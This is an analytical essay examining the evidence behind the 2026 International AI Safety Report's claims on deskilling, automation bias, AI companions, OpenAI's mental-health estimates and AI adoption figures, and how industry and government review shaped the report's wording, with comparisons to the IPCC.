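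| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The inexperienced doctors had gained roughly another year and a half of experience by the last phase, which could hide some damage from the software. Pedersen and colleagues note that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline when doctors worked without AI, has the same weakness.

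The Polish and Norwegian results can both be true. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once the software is gone. If so, the loss would still be a problem on a day when the software fails, but it would not last. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without the software, in a random order. Even a good trial of this kind would not establish a harm to society, which depends on how many patients later develop cancer when doctors and software work together.

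### Critical thinking

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a study of 666 people, found that heavy AI use was statistically linked to weaker critical thinking through cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid such as a shopping list or a calculator. The study relies largely on what participants reported about themselves, whereas the Polish and Norwegian doctors' findings were recorded.

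According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), the survey combined self-reports with performance tests, but Bengio and colleagues describe only a self-assessment scale about behaviour related to critical thinking. Their more cautious description is safer to rely on because it came after the journal corrected Gerlich's article in September 2025. Gerlich also counts virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so the heavy users in the study were not necessarily heavy users of chatbots.

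The participants filled in the survey only once, so it can't show whether using AI weakened their thinking or people who dislike hard thinking turned to AI. Age and education are possible confounders. Younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower, and better-educated participants scored higher regardless of how much they used AI. The role of offloading doesn't establish the direction of causation either, because someone who avoids mental effort would both offload more and use more AI.

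Self-assessment adds an error of unknown direction. People who have stopped checking what they read may not notice and may still rate themselves highly, in which case the study understates the harm. Seeing a chatbot argue better than they can may also lead people to rate their own thinking lower, which would make AI look harmful even if their thinking was unchanged and they were only judging it more accurately.

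Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. This shows that they made less effort, as expected with a labour-saving tool. To show a loss of ability, researchers have to test people after taking the tool away.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic ran a randomized experiment in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than a correlation among 666 people. But it concerns a different harm, because the assisted programmers learned less about something new in a single session. The quiz can't show whether they would have caught up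 within a month or whether an experienced programmer would lose existing skills. The result is most worrying for beginners such as junior writers, who learn the trade by doing the drafting that a chatbot can now do for them.

### Correcting an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied it by observing what people did. The researchers showed each of 2,784 paid online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written all of these figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

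Beck and colleagues randomized three conditions for each participant: whether they had to correct any figure they rejected, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus. The researchers then scored the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The 2026 Report mentions this, but not that their overall accuracy was no worse. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so they judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the other participants. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject both wrong and right suggestions.

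The Report adds that people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors, and it introduces both findings with the words "in a randomised experiment". But Beck and colleagues could not randomise attitudes, so they measured them in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants had taken. Sceptics caught more errors, but the reason may be some other difference, such as patience. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, so people who answer a survey may not behave like everyone else.

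The experiment also tested whether early interactions affect later behaviour. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how people treated the rest. Bengio and colleagues don't mention this contrary result, although they cite the experiment in the same passage where they write, on the basis of other studies, that early interactions with a system "strongly shape later behaviour".

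The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made anyone less accurate. Participants may have missed some errors because the task was hard. They caught 82% of the mistyped figures, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A person who doesn't know the rules will miss such an error whether a machine or a colleague made it.

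Checking ten tables took about nine minutes on average, and little depended on the answers. People may take more care in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field, and other studies of this kind found a much weaker bias. Many of the remaining studies had used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. But Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis, so it isn't limited to online workers.

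None of these experiments can show what happens over years. Someone who checks an AI system's figures every day might grow careless, or might learn where the system tends to go wrong. The harm to society would also depend on how many decisions people review this way and whether anyone else checks them.

### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often in the role of a friend or partner. The 2026 Report includes a chart from Auren Liu and colleagues' survey of 404 regular users. The most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment, fun and curiosity, followed by passing the time and reducing stress, and some users wanted companionship.

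The survey covered only regular users, so it missed anyone who had found the product dull or upsetting and stopped. It also didn't compare users with people who had never tried such a product. People also find it hard to report their reasons accurately. It is easier to tick "fun" than to admit to loneliness, and someone who started out of curiosity may not know why she still logs on every night.

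A list of reasons does not show harm. Bengio and colleagues also cite the same survey, among other studies, for a link between heavy use of companions and loneliness. But Liu and colleagues found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, while problematic use, neuroticism and the size of a person's social circle did. Even a strong link would not show whether companions cause loneliness, because lonely people have an obvious reason to talk to one.

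To find the direction of cause and effect, researchers have to assign companion use at random. The Report cites a randomised trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano that followed people over time and found no measurable effect on their social health. This is reassuring about ordinary people who start using a companion for a short while, but less so about people who choose one because they are lonely and use it for years. Researchers could not test harmful dependence in the same way, because no ethics committee would let them assign people to it.

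A trial also can't show how common dependence is. If one user in a thousand were vulnerable, that would be tens of thousands of people among tens of millions of users, but a small trial might easily include none of them. The 2026 Report's only estimate of how many users may be too attached to a chatbot comes from OpenAI.

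## Figures that only AI companies can supply

OpenAI could estimate how many people may be too attached to ChatGPT because it has their messages, the replies, the dates and a count of everyone else who used the service each week. A university survey reaches a few hundred users, who may not remember or want to admit what they typed last month. OpenAI can also follow the same account for years. If a junior writer asked a chatbot for ideas in January, rough drafts in May and finished leaflets by October, only the company that runs the chatbot would have a full record of the change.

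Developer-reported data are figures that an AI company publishes about its own products or users and that outsiders cannot recompute. The 2026 Report relies on them for several of its claims about jobs and autonomy.

### What the asterisk covers

Asterisks in the 2026 Report's reference list mark what Bengio and colleagues call "industry-affiliated references". These are papers published by a for-profit AI company, or papers with more than half of their authors at such a company. Readers can tell from the asterisk that the people behind a paper may have a stake in its conclusions.

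The asterisk doesn't show whether anyone outside the company can check a source's conclusions. In the section on autonomy, it marks both a Microsoft review of research into overreliance on AI and OpenAI's figures for users in mental distress. Readers can check the review against the studies it covers, but only OpenAI has the data needed to verify its figures.

The majority rule also misses some company involvement. The Report cites a randomised experiment on chatbot use by Cathy Fang and colleagues without an asterisk, because only four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. At least one other asterisk seems to have been left out by mistake, from a 2023 paper on governing AI agents that OpenAI published. People who read only the summary see no asterisks, because the summary has no references.

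### 490,000 people in crisis

Bengio and colleagues write that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. They combine this with the number of users to estimate how many "vulnerable individuals" talk to the chatbot each week:

0.07% × 700 million = 490,000

The percentage comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a 27 October post about improvements to the model. The number of users comes from a study with data up to July, and it was out of date by October. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, mentions that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the same percentage to 800 million users and got 560,000 people, 70,000 more than the older user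 count gives.

The percentage is the weaker of the two inputs. OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should respond, and had outside clinicians review the definitions. The post mentions a system that flags conversations but doesn't explain how it works or give its error rate. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, mainly by writing ideal answers, rating ChatGPT's replies and giving advice, but the post doesn't describe any of them examining a user. The experts agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and they might well agree less often on whether a stranger's message is a sign of mania.

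OpenAI disclosed much of this in its post, but Bengio and colleagues left the warnings out. OpenAI calls the 0.07% an initial estimate of "possible signs" and warns that it may change materially. Because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares it to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

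The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the warnings matter. Both columns produce exactly the 0.07% that OpenAI published.

| For every million weekly users | Many false alarms | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People who really show signs of a crisis | 250 | 1,000 |
| Of these, people the system flags | 200 | 600 |
| Other people it flags by mistake | 500 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 700 | 700 |
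| Real cases among 700 million users | 175,000 | 700,000 |

In the first column, the system wrongly flags only one in 2,000 of the people who are not in crisis, but five of every seven people it flags are not in crisis. In the second, it wrongly flags fewer people but misses 40% of the real cases. The true number of people in crisis could therefore be well below or well above 490,000.

A system can easily reach an error rate of one user in 2,000, because each user sends many messages. If 700 million users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure in the title of United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, each would send an average of about 25 a week. A system that judged messages one at a time and wrongly flagged only one in 50,000 would then wrongly flag about one user in 2,000 every week.

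Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, and some of those people use chatbots. One week's count can't show how many of the flagged users would have been in crisis that week without ChatGPT. The International AI Safety Report says there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. It uses the figure to support a narrower concern, that chatbots may worsen symptoms in people who are already ill. Supporting that would require data on what happened to these people after they used the chatbot.

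The Report's figure for emotional dependence has the same weaknesses, and the Report describes it in different terms from OpenAI's. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Bengio and colleagues quote this accurately, but as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence", which they define by craving, submission and persistent negative feelings. OpenAI's category covers possible signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A user who cancels dinner to keep chatting might fit OpenAI's description without fitting the Report's. OpenAI also notes that some users show signs of more than one problem, so the figures for different problems can't be added together.

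### What people ask ChatGPT to do

The 2026 Report also has a chart of what people use ChatGPT for. It comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the same study that supplied the number of users. Economists at OpenAI wrote the study with David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations.

Software removed personal information from the messages, and a language model then sorted each one by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No person read the messages. The researchers checked the model's labels against human judgements on a separate set of chatbot conversations. They worked in what United Nations University describes as a "data clean room", a secure system that runs only queries approved in advance and returns results only for groups of at least 100 users.

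Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%, and writing was the main use at work. These figures are far better evidence than a survey would be that people use AI for the kind of work junior writers do. But they don't show whether AI replaced a writer, because a request for a leaflet looks the same whether it comes from an editor who has just dismissed a writer or from a charity that could never afford one. Chatterji and colleagues also studied only the consumer product, so they would have missed a publisher whose staff use a company account.

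Bengio and colleagues use the chart to show that people bring demanding mental tasks to chatbots, and warn that users who routinely hand over such tasks may think about them less deeply. The chart shows that people have plenty of opportunity to hand over their thinking, but it can't show how much they still do themselves, because a student who asks for an explanation and works through it sends much the same message as one who copies it out.

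### Microsoft's map of adoption

The Report's map of AI use by country comes from Microsoft, which can see which AI sites many Windows users visit. To turn this into a share of each country's population aged 15 to 64, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, made several adjustments:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for phones

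Suppose that 20% of a country's Windows users use AI and 80% of its people have a computer, so 16% of the population uses AI on one. If the country's web traffic is split equally between phones and computers, the method assumes that another 16% use AI on a phone. It then subtracts the people it has counted twice, on the assumption that using AI on one device makes someone no more likely to use it on the other:

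16% + 16% − (16% × 16%) ≈ 29%

People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on their phone too. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to cause at most a slight overestimate. But if every phone user in this example also used AI on a computer, the true share would be 16%, not 29%.

Some users, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to send Microsoft their data. Where refusals are unusually common, the method blends the country's result with the world average. For example, if a country's users agree to share data at half the average rate, a measured 30% is blended with a world average of 14% to give 22%. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also makes countries look more alike than they do in the measured data. Other countries have too little data for their own estimate, so they receive a regional one. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger all have exactly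 8.71%, so the map can't show any difference between them.

Misra and colleagues found that AI use rises strongly with national income. This is partly due to their formula, which multiplies by computer ownership, and ownership is higher in rich countries. The adjustment for phones counteracts this where most people go online by phone, but it assumes that people split their AI use between devices the same way they split the rest of their browsing. The large gaps on the map, such as between Singapore (59%) and Mali (9%), are probably real, but a gap of two or three points between neighbours may come from the method.

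Microsoft's estimate for the United States was 26.3%, while the survey that Bengio and colleagues cite in the same section found that 46% of workers used generative AI by mid-2025. Microsoft also counts people without jobs, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so even if nobody else used AI, the survey would imply that about 32% of the whole group did. The rest of the difference may come from the survey's looser definition of a user or from Microsoft's adjustments.

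The 2026 Report's opening list of developments states that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This fits poorly with the Microsoft estimates, which put India at 14%, China at 15%, and Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Colombia between 15% and 21%. The claim is more accurate for Africa.

Microsoft has since updated the series in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which puts usage at 17.8% worldwide, 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the top-ranked United Arab Emirates. Microsoft acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect". Anyone can download the country estimates, but not the Windows data behind them. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes an earlier set with minor processing, so similar numbers on the two sites are not independent estimates.

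### When companies publish nothing

Companies rarely disclosed how much of their electricity went to AI, so researchers had to estimate it. The 2025 Report put AI's share of data centres' energy use at between 10% and 28%. If data centres used 400 terawatt-hours in a year, AI could account for anywhere from 40 to 112 terawatt-hours, and a government planning power stations would find that range hard to use.

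Researchers could at least attempt an estimate, because chips, buildings and power lines leave evidence outside the company, whereas private conversations leave much less. Without OpenAI's figures, the evidence on how many users are in distress would consist largely of small surveys and newspaper reports of individual tragedies.

The lack of a report from a company is informative only if the company is required to report. The 2025 Report noted that no major AI company had reported a high-profile leak of user data, and treated this as meaningful because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose such leaks. OpenAI published its mental health estimates voluntarily, so if a rival published none, its users may be in better mental health or it may never have checked.

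### Whether to rely on the companies' figures

Companies can choose which results to publish and when. OpenAI's post mainly reported that undesirable replies, as the company defined them, had fallen by 65–80%. It gave no earlier figure for the share of users in distress, so readers couldn't tell whether that share was rising. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable. The Census Bureau caused a similar problem when it changed its question on AI, but economists could read both versions and allow for the difference.

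Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, chose a favourable figure for its 2026 update. It reports that the number of American software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025. It considers this consistent with AI increasing demand for developers, though it says it is too early to know the full effect. The total comes from official statistics, and there is no reason to doubt it. But Microsoft doesn't break it down by age, and earlier payroll studies had found that the job losses were among young developers.

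A figure from a biased source can still be useful. OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that hundreds of thousands of its users might be psychotic or manic, so its admission that such users exist is more believable than a denial would have been. The size of the estimate is less reliable, because a company can honestly choose the most convenient of several reasonable definitions.

On balance, Bengio and colleagues were right to include the figures but should have kept OpenAI's caveats. They could have written that OpenAI estimates 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that the estimate may include many false alarms. That would have taken no more space than the calculation of 490,000. OpenAI and Microsoft both reviewed the draft, so someone at either company could have pointed out the missing caveats.

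### How outsiders get access

Outside researchers have mostly gained access to AI companies' internal data by invitation. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), Deming was presenting his research at OpenAI's headquarters when the company's chief economist proposed a joint study of its data. The collaboration produced the best available account of what people do with ChatGPT, but economists without an invitation could not have done the study and still can't repeat it.

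The experiment by Fang and colleagues was also a collaboration with OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, and the researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak and to have different kinds of conversation. Access to the company's product let the researchers measure how much people used it. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so this link is as ambiguous as the one in surveys of companion users. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show how using one compares with not using one.

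A clean room like the one in the ChatGPT study could help with this. Researchers could still study rare problems with its minimum group size of 100 users, because at a rate of 0.07%, a sample of about 143,000 users would include 100 that the system had flagged. They could compare users before and after a change to the model, or check whether heavy use usually came before or after the signs of distress. Clinicians could also interview volunteers among the flagged users, which would give the first real estimate of the false alarm rate.

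Since 29 October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has given approved researchers a legal right to request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines. The right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it, or its search function, as one of these services. It took effect about a month before the 2026 Report's cut-off for evidence, too late to contribute any data to the Report.

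A law that California passed in October 2025 makes reporting compulsory instead. Starting in July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Companies will not get to choose whether to report these figures, but the counts will vary with how readily each company's software detects a crisis. The company with the best detection may therefore appear to have the worst problem because it reports the most referrals.

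## How drafting and review shaped the claims

Eighteen companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on the draft of the 2026 Report. About 30 civil society groups and experts nominated by 29 governments also read it. People who sell AI and people who want to regulate it could therefore both ask for changes to a sentence about, for example, young writers' jobs. How much influence their requests had depended on who had the final say over the text.

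### Who decides the wording

Under the procedures that the UK government published in February 2024, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides a report's scope, picks its writers and settles its content, down to the wording. The Expert Advisory Panel only advises him. It should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, and the secretariat then collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits. If members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat seek a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version and must be given the option of having any remaining objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

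No government can therefore strike out a sentence, but governments can influence the text indirectly. They choose the panel members, many of whom are their own officials. Britain also supplies part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, and the rest comes from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. According to the July 2025 list of Bengio's panel, members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. Members who think the report is wrong will promote it badly, so Bengio has a reason to address their objections even though he could overrule them.

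These procedures covered only the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. For the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues give a shorter account. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a consolidated draft, and the writers used the comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues don't explain what happened when two reviewers wanted opposite changes, or whether a panel member could still publish a dissent. The 2026 Report states that its writers had full discretion over the content, as both earlier editions do in almost the same words.

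### Ireland's two dissents

The Interim Report ends with a short section called "Differing views". It has two entries, both from the panel's Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that Bengio had described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could suggest to readers that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared that policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

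In the second, he asked for future editions to assess generative AI's effects on society, including education, democratic processes and the supply of information. He wanted them to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also said that failing to discuss human rights assessments, done before developers build and release a system, was a significant omission.

The request for less gloom in one entry is compatible with the request for more harms in the other if his complaint was that the report described dangers without saying enough about what people could do to limit them. But a fuller treatment of regulation would have been awkward for the writers, who are not allowed to make policy recommendations.

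Later editions contain some of what Seoighe asked for. In the 2025 Report, Bengio added a statement that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications", and the labour section cites the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 Report includes a passage on the information people rely on to make decisions, but the report leaves human rights largely to other bodies, such as the UN panel. Seoighe may have prompted some of these changes, though other readers could easily have asked for the same things.

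Neither of the later editions lists a section of dissents in its contents, although Seoighe was still on the panel in 2025. Perhaps every member was satisfied, or some were unhappy but saw little point in writing a dissent. In 2026, members may also not have been offered the option. The UK government's notice on Bengio's panel still mentioned it in July 2025, while work on the 2026 Report was under way, but the procedures behind it had been written for the earlier editions. Both later reports acknowledge that contributors disagree, but neither names them.

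### Companies and the United States

In 2024, Bengio kept company representatives out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest. He acknowledged that this had a drawback, since companies do much of the research on AI's risks, and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. The exclusion was also incomplete, because governments could nominate anyone to the panel, and Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

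Fourteen companies then reviewed the 2025 Report, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI joined them for the 2026 Report. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the comments from industry and civil society had made it more comprehensive. He didn't explain how the writers dealt with the conflicts of interest that had worried him a year earlier.

A company reviewing a draft can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice, but it can also press for softer language about its products. One case suggests that companies had limited success in softening the language, or didn't try very hard. The 2026 Report gives an estimate of 490,000 ChatGPT users in crisis without including OpenAI's warnings about false alarms, although OpenAI had a motive and good grounds to object.

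No trade union reviewed the report in either year, which is strange for a report that discusses jobs. Economists were better represented. Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have modest effects on the whole economy over the next decade, was a senior adviser to both full editions. Anton Korinek, who has modelled scenarios in which wages collapse, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report.

Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 Report and then declined to back the final version. If the writers adopted any of those comments, the American government helped shape a text it didn't endorse. Saif Khan, an official from the US Department of Commerce, sat on Bengio's panel for the first two editions. In July 2025 the panel list included a new American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department, but the published 2026 Report lists no American. It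 is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or was simply pulling back from international agreements, as it did from several others around that time.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments have far more control over the IPCC's climate reports. Scientists write the long chapters and draft a summary for policymakers, which government delegates then go through with them line by line. *IPCC approves summary for policymakers, reserves on full scientific report on adaptation* (Chiew, 2014) reported that one such session in 2014 ran nearly a day over.

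Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), authors may afterwards change the chapters only to correct minor errors or make them consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the consistency changes in writing. Wording that diplomats negotiate for the summary can therefore lead to edits in the chapters.

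More than 650 people from 135 countries and 121 observer organisations met in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 to approve an IPCC summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC 'Summary for Policymakers'*. Saudi Arabia's delegates resisted language that identified fossil fuels as the root cause of the climate crisis. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) describes the tactics that co-chairs, authors and delegates use in approval sessions, and finds that countries differ greatly in their ability to take part.

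In return, outsiders can see much of how a report was drafted and reviewed. The IPCC publishes its drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. Its 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments. A reader who wonders why a sentence about rainfall became vaguer between drafts can look up who asked for the change and how the authors replied. The rules are also public, and the IPCC (2013) had amended them seven times since adopting them in 1999.

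Before the UN's AI panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a process for it that falls between letting a Chair decide and requiring all governments to agree. A council of governments would aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority could amend the text or approve the final report, which would include notes of dissent. On a council of 30, blocking a sentence would take 11 members. By comparison, one determined government can hold up a sentence for hours at the IPCC, while governments cannot formally stop a sentence in Bengio's series, however many object.

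### What agreement can do to a sentence

Even without a veto, a group that wants to agree will tend to choose some sentences over others. Suppose publishers in one country used to hire 1,000 junior writers a year and now hire 900. Five experts estimate how many junior writing jobs AI removed, and their answers are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 250.

| Possible sentence | Who objects |
|---|---|
| AI removed about 100 posts | Four of the five |
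| AI could reduce the hiring of junior writers | Nobody |
| Some experts find no effect, while others find a large one | Nobody |
| Hiring fell from 1,000 to 900 | Nobody |

Only the sentence in the top row, which contains the middle estimate, would help a minister decide how much to spend on training. It is also the only one that anybody would dispute. The five could also avoid a dispute by leaving the subject out. Some passages in the systemic sections look as if they avoid disputes in each of these ways, though wording can change for other reasons.

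The softening is clearest on inequality. The 2025 Report said that labour automation by AI was "likely to exacerbate inequality", because more income would go to the owners of capital and less to workers. The 2026 Report said only that AI "could widen" inequality, which would be true even if the chance were 5%. The 2026 passage cites no new finding that would explain the weaker wording, and one estimate it does cite, that AI may add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, points towards more inequality. However, the Interim Report had also used "could", so the stronger wording of 2025 may have been the exception. The change may also reflect the 2026 section's shorter length and different lead writers.

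Reporting both sides of expert disagreements has had the opposite effect, because it can make a minority's fears look more widely shared than they are. In 2024, Bengio described scenarios in which AI causes a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as "relatively fringe" among economists. The 2025 Report called similar claims controversial. The 2026 Report said that some economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, while others argued that automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. It didn't indicate that the second view had recently been considered fringe. Economists may reasonably have changed their minds as AI improved, but the 2026 wording would fit a split of 95 to 5 as well as an even one.

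Replacing a causal claim with a purely descriptive one can introduce a mistake. The 2025 Report stated that ChatGPT "had caused" a 2% drop in writing jobs on an online platform within four months. The 2026 Report uses the same figure from the same study, but says that the jobs "declined by 2%" after ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues had measured the 2% drop relative to a comparison group of other freelancers. The actual number of writing jobs might therefore have fallen by more than 2% if the whole platform was shrinking, or even risen if it was growing. The causal wording was open to challenge, but it was closer to what the study had measured.

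The labour section also lost most of its material on what happens to people who lose their jobs. The 2025 Report cited research in which displaced workers were 50–100% more likely to die in the following year, and 10–15% more likely in each of the next 20 years. Other studies found that wages stayed 5–30% lower for up to two decades, even after people found new work. The 2026 Report replaces this with a remark that earlier periods of automation brought "significant hardship". An editor could defend the cut because the studies were about job loss in general, not AI, but it leaves readers with less idea of how badly workers could be harmed if the worrying forecasts are right.

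The 2025 Report explains that it often avoids confident views because scientists have not yet reached a consensus on the risks. This general policy may matter as much as any of these edits. It makes confidence depend on how far experts agree, and their agreement depends only partly on the quality of the evidence. Claims about diffuse harms are at a particular disadvantage, because no single event will force economists to agree about unfilled vacancies, and they can disagree for years while the evidence improves.

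The statements that the 2026 Report presents as widely agreed are very broad. Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on three findings, none of which mentions jobs or autonomy: that AI is improving faster than many experts expected, that evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that risk management is getting better but still insufficient.

### Whether consensus bodies understate harm

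Climate researchers have argued about this for longer. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, examined the common accusation that climate scientists are alarmists and concluded that they tend to be too cautious instead. The IPCC's assessments of the physical science had underpredicted at least some of the main effects of warming. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it partly to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Scientists who follow those norms will require more proof of a frightening result than of a dull one.

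Sea level projections are a good example of how this can happen without dishonesty. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model it well enough to give a number. In 2013, with better models, the IPCC gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. The two reports used different scenarios, so ice doesn't account for all the difference. But a planner who had built a sea wall for the top of the 2007 range would not have allowed for a danger that scientists knew about but couldn't yet estimate.

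Seeking consensus pushes an estimate down only when it is easier to object that a claim goes too far than that it doesn't go far enough. Suppose one expert thinks AI removed no writing jobs and another thinks it removed 250. The group will publish zero if the first can block any higher figure, and 250 if the second can block any lower one. Scientists plausibly find it easier to object that a claim goes too far, because they can be mocked for raising a false alarm, while hardly anyone gets blamed for failing to write a warning.

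Other climate scientists dispute the history. In comments for Science Feedback, a site where scientists check press coverage, Alexis Berg of Harvard criticised a newspaper article claiming that the field had badly underestimated climate change. He said scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Both sides could be right, because projections of average temperature can hold up well while those for ice sheets or ozone turn out too low. If so, understatement is greatest where measurement is hardest, and diffuse harms would be especially likely to be understated because they are hard to measure.

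Defenders of consensus also argue that review filters out weak claims, including some that exaggerate harm. The 2026 Report offers mixed support for this. Its reviewers let through the claim about AI adoption and junior workers and the figure of 490,000, both stated more firmly than the evidence allowed. They also missed errors that made the evidence look less worrying, such as the "6%" fall in doctors' detection rate and the "no effect" on total employment. The mistakes go in both directions, and they look more like the work of busy people summarising hundreds of studies than a bias towards playing down harm.

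There is somewhat better evidence that experts have underestimated what AI can do. In a late note to the 2025 Report, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. An economist who relied on those experts would have expected AI to affect office work later than it might. But experts who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its harms, since employers may be slow to use what a model can do.

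The other reply is that governments are more likely to act on a text they helped to check. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large group of researchers argued from experience with climate change that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards acting together. They credited the British-led report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time but had reservations about how it had been set up. Their own paper carries a notice that they don't necessarily agree with every point in it. Such a notice is another way for a large group to publish something definite, because nobody has to defend the whole text, but it would work less well for a report that ministers are supposed to treat as common ground.

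It is hard to judge how much trust the series gained by consulting so widely. A minister in Kenya or Indonesia can at least ask a compatriot who read the draft whether the section on jobs is sound. But the United States government, in whose country most of the leading AI companies are based, read the drafts and still withheld its support.

### What outsiders cannot check

Under the founding principles for the series, the process is meant to be open and publicly known, except for matters that governments must keep confidential. Readers know who wrote and reviewed each edition. But the secretariat seems to have published no drafts, review comments or replies to those comments, so readers can see that a sentence changed between editions but not why.

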